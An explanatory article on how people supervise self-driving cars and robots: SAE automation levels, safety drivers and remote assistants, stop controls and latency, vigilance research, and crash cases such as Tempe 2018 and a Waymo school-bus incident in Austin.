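# Human supervision of self-driving cars and robots, and how it can train them

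## Who watches an automated machine, and why

Human supervision of automated vehicles and robots means keeping a person ready to stop, correct or advise a machine that otherwise runs on its own software. The person may sit in the vehicle, follow it in another car, or work at a desk in a distant city. Companies that run robotaxis (taxis that software drives), driverless trucks and delivery robots employ these people for safety and because the machines still get stuck. A newer reason is to collect training data for machine learning. When a person steps in, the vehicle's computers can record the situation the software handled badly and what the person did, and developers can train the next version of the software on that record.

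### How the SAE levels divide the work

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The usual definition of that task comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other road users, but not choosing the destination. An ADS's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that developers build it for. For a robotaxi, this might be the streets of one city center.

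The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, starting at Level 0, which has none. At Level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels a human driver supervises and does the rest of the driving. From Level 3 upward an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire task, though at Level 3 a person must still be able to take over on request. Level 4 removes that requirement as long as the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain, and Level 5 has no such limit.

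The watcher's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, explained the boundary using Super Cruise as an example. Super Cruise is a Level 2 feature from General Motors that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Wendling argued that people who use it are still driving, because it may fail without warning. They have to notice for themselves when a car cuts in or a load falls off a truck.

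A Level 3 system must handle urgent moments itself before handing over to a person. In the standard's example, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene. The ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person in the seat takes over and steers around the wreck. At Level 4, nobody has to respond. If a driverless vehicle develops a serious fault, the ADS switches on the hazard lights, steers to the shoulder and parks, which puts the vehicle in a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 systems can do the same where there is a shoulder, but they cannot guarantee it on a bridge without one, so a person must stay available.

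A level applies to the feature running at the time, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The system's design determines a person's role, whatever that person actually does, so someone who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The levels therefore describe who is supposed to be watching. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) object in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that journalists and the public now use the standard too, although its language serves only technical experts. Wendling concedes that the standard is an engineering document, but complains about marketing terms such as "Level 2-Plus", which the standard does not include. Clear language matters because a driver who mistakes a Level 2 car for a Level 3 car has a reason to stop watching.

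### Where the watchers sit

Developers put people in several places, and the place largely determines what a person can notice and do.

| Watcher | Sees | Can do | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, in the driver's seat | The road directly, and the car's displays | Brake, steer or switch off the ADS at once | Safe driving throughout the trip |
| Safety monitor, elsewhere in the vehicle | The road directly, often from a worse angle | Stop the vehicle, often without any means to steer it | Noticing danger in time to stop |
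| Person in a following car | The vehicle from behind and the traffic near it | Use whatever radio or remote link the company provides; walk up to a stopped car | Spotting trouble and responding to it |
| Remote assistant | Camera views and the software's picture of the scene | Answer a question, approve a plan, suggest a path | The quality of the advice |
| Remote driver | Camera views that arrive after a delay | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | The driving, while in control |
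| Attendant of warehouse, delivery or household robots | The machines nearby, or camera views and alarms | Stop a robot, clear its way, restart it, sometimes steer it | Keeping people safe and the work moving |

One company may use several of these at once. Tesla told California's utilities regulator that its robotaxi service uses both human drivers in the cars and remote operators, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in January 2026 that robotaxis in Austin, Texas, were running with no safety monitor on board. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites a report from the news site Electrek that Tesla appeared to have people follow those robotaxis in another car for the entire trip, which would mean people were still watching them.

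The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is a fine one that depends on what the human does. Wendling gives the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. A person at the operations center who steers the vehicle around with a joystick is driving remotely, which makes the vehicle Level 3. If the person instead sends instructions that the ADS carries out, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle stays at Level 4.

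In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, answered that its specialists can only give information or advice and have no means of driving a truck (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave much the same answer. Only Tesla reported that its operators may drive a car remotely, at low speed and as a last resort.

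What these workers see varies by company. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have live views from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional rendering of what the car's sensors have detected, and a rewind control. Motional's agents see data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Zoox, which Amazon owns, also shows its staff the ADS's next planned action. This seems the most useful information for supervision, because a worker who can see the plan has a chance to object to it. A worker who receives only a question can't assess anything beyond that question.

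The companies are firm that the ADS does the driving and remote staff only advise, but their personnel rules suggest that the advice matters more than this implies. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and requires remedial training before they return to live work. May Mobility counsels staff individually about poor decisions and dismisses them if the problem persists or is severe enough.

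People also supervise robots off the road, usually with more time to act. A warehouse attendant frees a machine that has dropped a box or halted at an obstacle. A remote worker may guide a delivery robot over a difficult street crossing, and an operator may move a household robot's arms through a chore that its software cannot yet manage. A wheeled robot in an aisle can nearly always stop safely, but stopping can be dangerous for a car in a fast lane or a robot holding something hot above a child.

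### In the loop, on the loop, or on call

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, called the idea behind all these jobs supervisory control, and explained it at length in the 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*. A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing with a goal, correcting and measuring again. A person at a steering wheel runs this loop continuously. In supervisory control, a computer runs the loop, and a person gives it instructions from time to time while receiving information about its progress.

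This arrangement tolerates latency, the delay before a signal arrives, well because the machine makes quick corrections on board. A slow connection postpones the next instruction but doesn't make the machine swerve. Waymo and Zoox both argue that delay therefore matters less for their remote assistants than it would for remote drivers. An assistant who looks at an old picture can still give a wrong answer, even when the car is driving smoothly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, points out that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

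Engineers say that a person is "in the loop" when the machine must wait for approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself and the person watches and may step in. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. The machine that needs approval stays where it is, which causes a delay, while the other keeps going, even if it is making a mistake.

A safety driver is on the loop for the whole trip. May Mobility's agents are in the loop for particular choices because they approve or suggest maneuvers that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior, although the ADS can still reject what they propose. Zoox writes that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. Waymo's agents are neither in nor on the loop between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that they do not continuously monitor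 any vehicle or group of vehicles. They wait in a pool, answer a request and return to the pool, so "on call" describes them better. This difference affects both safety and training, because an agent who waits for requests cannot catch a mistake if the software never sends a request about it.

### One request, from the car to the answer

One such request is on public record because it went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students, for which Texas law requires traffic to stop. The ADS stopped the car. Several other vehicles then drove past the bus illegally, and the ADS sent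 a question to remote assistance: "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

According to Waymo, software usually matches a request like this with a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the camera views, rewinds them if necessary, and enters an answer, on average within seconds. Meanwhile, the ADS remains in control and keeps processing sensor data. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the ADS resolves the question before an answer arrives, and the agent's work goes unused.

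This time the answer affected what the car did. School Bus Fleet reported that an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No" and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

Every company had assured Markey that its ADS would disregard dangerous advice, and the senator's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance. It does, but more for advice about what signals mean than for advice about which path to take. The companies describe their safeguard for suggested paths in the most detail. Before the car moves, the ADS checks the path with its sensors and will not proceed if a pedestrian has stepped into it. A Waymo video shows a car delaying a suggested maneuver because a cyclist is approaching. But a path past a school bus can be physically clear and still illegal. In Austin, the ADS had requested confirmation of what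 the bus's signals meant, and it probably had little evidence strong enough to overrule the reply.

Sometimes remote guidance isn't enough to get a car moving, and a person has to drive it. In March 2026 another Waymo in Austin stopped sideways across a road, partway through a U-turn, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the ambulance found another route, and a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. The officer got into the front seat and, with their help, switched off the automated driving and drove the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

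### From an intervention to a better driver

Developers hope each such episode will make the next one less likely. The method is a cycle of five steps: watch, step in, record, retrain and test again. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a fallen tree because the only way around it crosses a lane divider, which its programming forbids. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes how an agent would respond to such a scene, by drawing a path on a screen or approving one the software has already generated. The ADS checks the path again and drives it. Computers store the scene and the path. Engineers add the episode to the software's training data, retrain the software, and test the new version before releasing it to the fleet. People then watch the new version, which will make different mistakes.

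Engineers retrain a policy, the learned rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does. A car's policy takes in camera images, the car's speed and the planned route, and outputs either a steering angle and an acceleration or a path for the next few seconds. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the outputs score better on some measure. Developers call this post-training when the model already works.

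Imitation learning trains a policy to copy human behavior. Each training example pairs a scene with the action a person took in it. If the person passed a traffic cone at a distance of 1.5 meters and the policy proposes half a meter, the error is one meter. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the error on this example and many thousands of others. But good drivers seldom drift toward a curb, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of how to steer away from one. A safety driver's corrections supply these missing examples because each correction starts from a position the policy has steered the car into.

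Reinforcement learning needs no human actions to copy. The developer writes a reward, which is a rule that turns results into a number, perhaps one point for each meter of progress and minus a thousand for hitting a cone. The policy tries different actions, and training makes those that lead to a higher total more likely. Most of this happens in simulation, where collisions do no damage. The hard part is choosing the reward. If hitting a cone lost only two points, the policy could learn to knock cones over whenever that gained it more than two meters of progress. Human interventions can help here too, because a person who steps in has judged that something was going badly, even if nobody wrote a rule for it.

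Interventions are attractive as training data because rare situations are hard to find. Motional says 99% of driving is routine, though the figure is best read as a loose one. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, and nobody could look through all of that for the odd flooded street or misplaced row of cones. An intervention marks where such a situation occurred and often supplies a solution. In its reply to Markey, Motional says that paths a human has reviewed "can become high-confidence training data" and so reduce the need for help.

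The published evidence that training on interventions works is limited. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional attributes the fall to better lane changing and avoidance but does not say how much of that improvement came from training on interventions. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of requests increased, even if cars stopped at obstacles as often as before. Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially but gives no figure, and all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in.

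The school bus case shows how the cycle can go wrong. In a log, the agent's mistaken "No" looks like any correct answer, and a developer who trained on it without review would teach the software that it may pass a bus with its stop arms out. Updating the software does not always fix the problem either. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo had issued an update to address its cars' behavior around school buses.

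## Giving the watcher a way to stop or correct the machine

A watcher who notices a mistake can correct it only with the controls the designers provided. Some controls stop the machine, others change its plan, and a few let the person drive. Nearly all of them rely on the software to carry out part of the correction, and the software can fail at that too.

### Stopping in the lane

The simplest control stops the car where it is. When Tesla launched its robotaxis in June 2025, the safety monitor had a "Stop In Lane" button on the car's touchscreen. Futurism (2025) describes a video of a monitor using it in the first days of the service. A Model Y was turning toward the curb to drop off its passenger while a UPS truck was reversing into the same spot. The monitor tapped the button, and the car stopped just short of the truck.

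The button can stop the car but can't back it up, so if the truck had kept reversing, the car would still have been in its way. A touchscreen is also slower to use than a brake pedal, because people can find a pedal by feel but usually have to look at a screen to hit the right spot. At 10 mph, every extra half second adds 2.2 meters of travel.

Other drivers may not expect the stop. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reprints the company's accounts of 17 crashes. In six of them, another road user ran into a Tesla that was waiting at a traffic light or stop sign, where people behind should expect a stationary car. They would have much less warning if a car stopped in a moving lane.

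Stopped cars may be safe for their passengers, but they can also block other traffic, including emergency crews. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, identified a pattern of such interference by driverless cars and demanded a solution from their makers. The blocked vehicles included fire trucks and ambulances, according to the title of Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026). During a San Francisco power outage in 2025, driverless vehicles stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

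### Pulling over

A pull-over command clears the lane but requires more driving. The ADS has to find a gap at the edge of the road, signal, slow down and steer into it, sometimes across a bicycle lane. It may have to do this with a damaged car. In January 2026 a Tesla in Austin punctured a tire on uneven pavement, slowed to 18 mph to pull over, and hit the corner of a curb with the same tire.

The worst known case involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

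Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, a type of crash after which it would try to leave the lane. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The company then recalled 950 cars to update their software so they would stay still after a similar crash. Nobody had ordered the maneuver, but a remote worker who saw only a stopped car in a traffic lane might well have done so. After any contact with a person, staying still seems the better default, even if the car blocks the road, because someone can look under it before it moves.

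### Braking and steering by hand

A safety driver has the ordinary pedals and steering wheel. Pressing the brake slows the car directly and normally switches off the automated driving, so the person has to finish the maneuver. This handover can be dangerous. On some driver-assistance systems, turning the wheel ends the automatic steering but leaves the automatic speed control on, so a driver who forgets this may steer around an obstacle while the car accelerates back toward its set speed.

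A steering wheel is more useful to a monitor at higher speeds. Suppose a car can either brake at 6 m/s² or swerve two meters to the side, with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². At 30 mph it needs 15 meters to stop and 19 meters to swerve, so braking is better. At 60 mph it needs 60 meters to stop but only 38 meters to swerve. A monitor with only a stop button is therefore at little disadvantage on a city street, but on a highway can't avoid some obstacles that a monitor with a steering wheel could, provided that the next lane is free.

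### Stopping from a distance

With a remote stop, the picture has to travel to the person and the command has to travel back. The distance the car covers between the appearance of a danger and standstill is

d = v(t + 2L) + v²/2a

where v is the car's speed, t is the person's reaction time, L is the one-way latency and a is the braking rate. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes come on, and the second is the braking distance. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s².

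| Speed | Person in the car (L = 0) | Remote person (L = 0.25 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 35.1 m | 41.8 m |
| 10 mph | 8.4 m | 10.6 m |

The car covers the extra meters at full speed, before it begins to brake, so even a few can cause a collision. Suppose an obstacle appears 35.1 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 mph. A person in the car who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops just in time. A remote person who reacts equally fast hits the obstacle at 20 mph. At 10 mph, with the obstacle 8.4 meters ahead, the remote person's car hits it before starting to brake. The reaction time leaves 1.7 meters, just enough to stop, but the car travels 2.2 meters during the signal delay.

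These figures also assume that the remote person is already watching the right camera, which an on-call agent is not. Waymo states in its reply to Markey that requests to its remote staff are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time, which it leaves to the ADS. Remote stops are more useful for problems that develop more slowly. For example, Motional's agents may direct a car to stop safely at an emergency scene while they assess the scene.

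A command can also fail to arrive. The usual protection is to make the vehicle treat a lost connection as a stop command. If Motional's car loses its link during a support session, it moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. An immediate stop is easier to verify, but a network failure could then leave many cars stopped in traffic at once.

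Senator Markey asked the companies for their latencies, and his office's report gathers the answers from their letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms (median) | None published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | None published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
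| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | None published | None published |

A single latency figure can mislead because the delay can differ by direction. Motional's video takes nearly four times as long to travel from the car as commands take to travel back, probably because video is far bulkier. The two delays add up to 380 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 5.1 meters. Worst cases matter more than averages for a stop control. If May Mobility's 500 milliseconds applies in each direction, a car at 30 mph would travel 13.4 meters farther than it would with no delay.

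The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also disputes Waymo's claim that distance matters much less than network layout, because Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency. Waymo's evidence is that its two US centers have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Both arguments have some merit. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the 11,000 kilometers from San Francisco to Manila take at least 55 milliseconds, more than half of the 100-millisecond gap between Waymo's domestic and overseas latency.

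When the watcher gives advice, though, the seconds they need to think matter more than either figure. A pedestrian can walk across a traffic lane in three seconds.

### Suggesting a path or answering a question

When a remote agent suggests a path, the ADS decides whether and how to drive it. In Motional's example of a blocked pickup area, the agent may ask for two lane changes in a row instead of waiting for traffic to clear. Tesla's staff can also change a destination or waypoint, or "nudge" a car a short distance forward or backward at low speed.

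The agent chooses the path from camera images and can easily misjudge a narrow gap or miss something in tall grass. The scene can also change before the car moves. The onboard check works well for such changes, but it helps less if the path leads somewhere worse, such as a street with no room to turn around. The car may drive the whole path safely and still end up more stuck than before.

A yes-or-no answer is quicker to give but carries less information. The ADS weighs it against its sensor data. An agent who can only press "Yes" or "No" cannot answer "yes, but the officer is waving you through", so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Asking whether a lane is closed doesn't distinguish between a lane closed to everyone and one closed only to trucks. An "Unsure" button that keeps the car where it is and brings in a second person would reduce the pressure to guess.

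### Do vehicles refuse unsafe advice?

If an ADS reliably refuses unsafe advice, a human error only causes a delay. The companies offer some evidence that their systems do this. Waymo says it validates in every software release cycle that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions as designed. Motional reports no crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to audit its remote assistance in 2025. Waymo says the auditors examined training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving, but it does not mention any test of how the cars respond to a wrong answer.

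An ADS often asks for help because its own rules leave it no acceptable move. If it applied the same rules to the agent's suggestion, it would have to reject that too. Helpful advice therefore has to relax some rule, and the vehicle can veto the advice only for breaking one of the others.

Those almost certainly include not hitting an object the sensors can detect, but they offer little protection against a wrong answer like the one about the school bus in Austin. Zoox writes that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but software that needs a person to supply a fact is poorly equipped to detect a false answer.

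Developers could measure how often the ADS refuses bad advice by replaying thousands of recorded requests in simulation with wrong answers and unsafe paths inserted. They would also have to measure how often it refuses good advice, since a vehicle that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first test. None of the seven companies gave Markey either number.

### Driving from a distance

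Waymo and Tesla can both move a stuck car remotely, but their limits differ widely. Waymo's tool is for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla says in a letter that its operators can take direct control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, it says that direct control begins only when the car is stationary. The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla argues that direct control lets a car in a bad position move promptly, without waiting for a first responder or company staff to reach it. The argument has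 merit, because stopped robotaxis often block emergency crews.

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a Tesla had stopped on the right side of a street and would not continue. A remote operator took over, turned left across the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The safety monitor in the car had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. Early one morning in January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove straight ahead into a construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026).

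Both speeds are below Tesla's 10 mph cap, so the cap alone would not have prevented either crash, and having a monitor on board did not prevent them either. At 8 mph, with the same reaction time and braking as before, a person in the car needs 6.4 meters to stop it, which is most of the way across a residential street. The monitor would also first have to realize that the operator was making a mistake. It is unclear from the reports whether either monitor tried to stop the car.

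The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, with no passenger in the car. An operator was helping a Tesla out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope. As the operator continued the recovery, the car struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of that report. The low speed kept the damage small, but neither the operator nor the software had noticed the stump. Two more crashes followed in August. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes a car in Dallas that touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and one in Austin that hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

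Every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, as Lambert (2026) emphasizes in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, but this proves little because the data come only from crash reports. Calculating a crash rate would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla does not publish. The operators also take over cars that are already in tight places, where even a good driver might scrape something.

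*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five remote-driving crashes among the company's 43 robotaxi reports and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. The absence is expected because Waymo and Zoox staff do not drive the cars remotely, and it does not show how often their advice contributes to a crash. The newsletter also points out that Tesla coded its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, so anyone who relied on that field alone would blame the software for a human's driving.

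Tesla could remotely drive its cars more slowly and keep most of the benefit. With a one-way latency of 0.25 seconds, a remote driver needs 10.6 meters to stop a car from 10 mph but 1.9 meters from 2 mph. Moving a car 20 meters out of an intersection takes about 18 seconds longer at the slower speed.

### Emergency stops on robots

Factory engineers defined how machines should stop long before robotaxis existed. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, it uses the motors to come to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterward. Another standard, ISO 13850, requires emergency stops to be category 0 or category 1, since a machine can still move if its motors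 have power.

Category 0 suits a robot arm that is bolted to the floor. When the current stops, spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints and the arm freezes. But a gripper that depends on power may drop what it is holding, and a frozen arm may keep a person pinned against a wall. Designers therefore use grippers that stay closed without power and give rescuers a way to move the joints by hand.

A legged robot has no such resting state while it is standing. Its computer measures the body's tilt and adjusts the forces at the joints hundreds of times a second to keep it balanced. Cutting the power ends these corrections. If the joints go slack, the legs fold, and a body 0.9 meters above the ground can hit it in about 0.4 seconds. If brakes lock the joints, the robot tips over like a pole, and a small lean nearly triples every 0.3 seconds. A humanoid as heavy as an adult may then fall on the person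 who pressed the button.

A category 1 stop avoids this by having the robot sit or crouch before the power goes off. The software kit for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, offers both an immediate power cut and one that waits for the robot to settle. But settling takes time and depends on the same sensors and computer whose failure may be why someone pressed stop. The robot may also be unable to settle on a staircase or with a leg caught in something.

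The gentlest way to stop a humanoid is often to have it stand still under power, which is called a category 2 stop, but this does not qualify as an emergency stop. A practical design would give the watcher two controls, one that makes the robot hold still and one that cuts the power. The watcher would use the first for most mistakes and keep the second for a robot that is already hurting someone or no longer follows commands. The watcher would need to use even the first control carefully if the robot were carrying a pan of hot oil, because an abrupt halt can spill the oil.

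## Keeping the watcher alert and right

A stop button helps only if the person next to it notices the danger in time and understands what they see. Safety drivers may go weeks without anything to correct, so the main risk is that they stop paying attention. Remote assistants look at a scene in response to a request, and the main risk is that they answer it wrongly.

### Waiting for something that hardly ever happens

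During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested the effect in a laboratory and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial once per second and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. These double jumps happened 12 times every half hour for two hours. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

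Mackworth's percentages don't apply directly to safety drivers, because a street is more interesting than a blank dial. But his volunteers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. If a car averages 25 mph and needs one intervention every 10,000 miles, its safety driver waits 400 hours between interventions, or about three months of six-hour workdays.

Even people who aren't tired are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that there was almost never one to find and gave up searching sooner.

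An alarm may not solve this, because real dangers are so rare that most alarms would be false. Even if the alarm caught every real danger and sounded falsely only once in ten hours, the safety driver would hear 40 false alarms for each real one. Most people would soon stop treating the alarm as urgent.

Better software makes the wait between needed interventions longer. If the car improves tenfold, the safety driver waits 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. The improved car can still be safer overall, even if the driver misses more. A driver who misses 10% of needed interventions at the old rate lets one mistake through every 100,000 miles. If the longer wait raises the miss rate to 30%, the improved car makes one uncorrected mistake every 333,000 miles. The danger is that managers still count on the driver to catch nearly everything.

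Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied control rooms, described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to check that the automation is working, a task people do badly. The operator must also take over when something unusual happens. That requires more skill than routine work, but the operator has been losing skill through lack of practice. Her argument fits safety drivers closely but remote assistants less well, because they get steady practice, at least at answering requests.

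### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

In its preliminary findings, the NTSB reported that the car was traveling at 43 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg 115 meters ahead, six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It took until 1.3 seconds before the impact to determine that the car needed to brake hard. The board's final report, in 2019, revised the two times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

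Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, because false detections would have made the car brake erratically. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. According to the final report, a warning had sounded 0.2 seconds earlier, far too late for anyone to react.

The camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down 166 times in just under 22 minutes, for 31% of that time. Her last glance down lasted 5.3 seconds and ended half a second before the impact, so it began at almost the same moment the sensors detected Herzberg. Tempe police found that her phone had been streaming a television show, although she told the NTSB that she had been checking the car's display.

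A car at 43 mph needs 60 meters to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At that speed it covers 60 meters in 3.1 seconds, so a driver who recognized the danger more than 3.1 seconds before impact could have stopped in time. The road was dark, which makes it hard to say when an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg, but the police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

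Uber had also removed some of the protection against this kind of lapse. Its test cars used to carry two employees, one ready to take over and one who watched what the computers detected and labeled data on a laptop. Uber cut the crew to one a few months before the crash. Some employees told managers that working alone would make it harder to stay alert. The company said the second person had been there for data work, not for safety. Even if that was so, a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed someone watching television.

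The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of safety drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. The company had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

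### How quickly people take over

In most laboratory experiments, a signal tells the driver to take over. Vasquez got no such signal until the last moment, so her task was harder than that of the drivers in these experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 78 meters. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers who were holding a device took longer, and those who had already practiced a takeover were quicker.

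In takeovers, slow individuals matter more than the average. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, enough to travel 800 meters. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so these times are more useful for deciding how early to send a routine request than for predicting who would crash. Even a successful takeover may come well after the software's mistake, which is a problem if developers use the takeover as training data.

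Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to respond to a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 drivers each spend about half an hour on a closed track in a car that steered and kept its distance reliably. Then the car ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel, but many had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

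Drivers also learn how to satisfy attention warnings. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people used Tesla's Autopilot for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles and receiving 3,858 attention warnings. They let warnings escalate 64% less often in the last week than in the first, but they also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning. A trained safety driver who fears dismissal might behave better than these ordinary drivers, though Vasquez had been trained too.

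### A wrong answer in Austin

In the Austin school bus case of January 12, 2026, the software detected the hazard. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car, with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was facing the other way on an undivided street. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and another passed on the Waymo's right while the ADS waited for remote assistance. After the agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", the Waymo drove on and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

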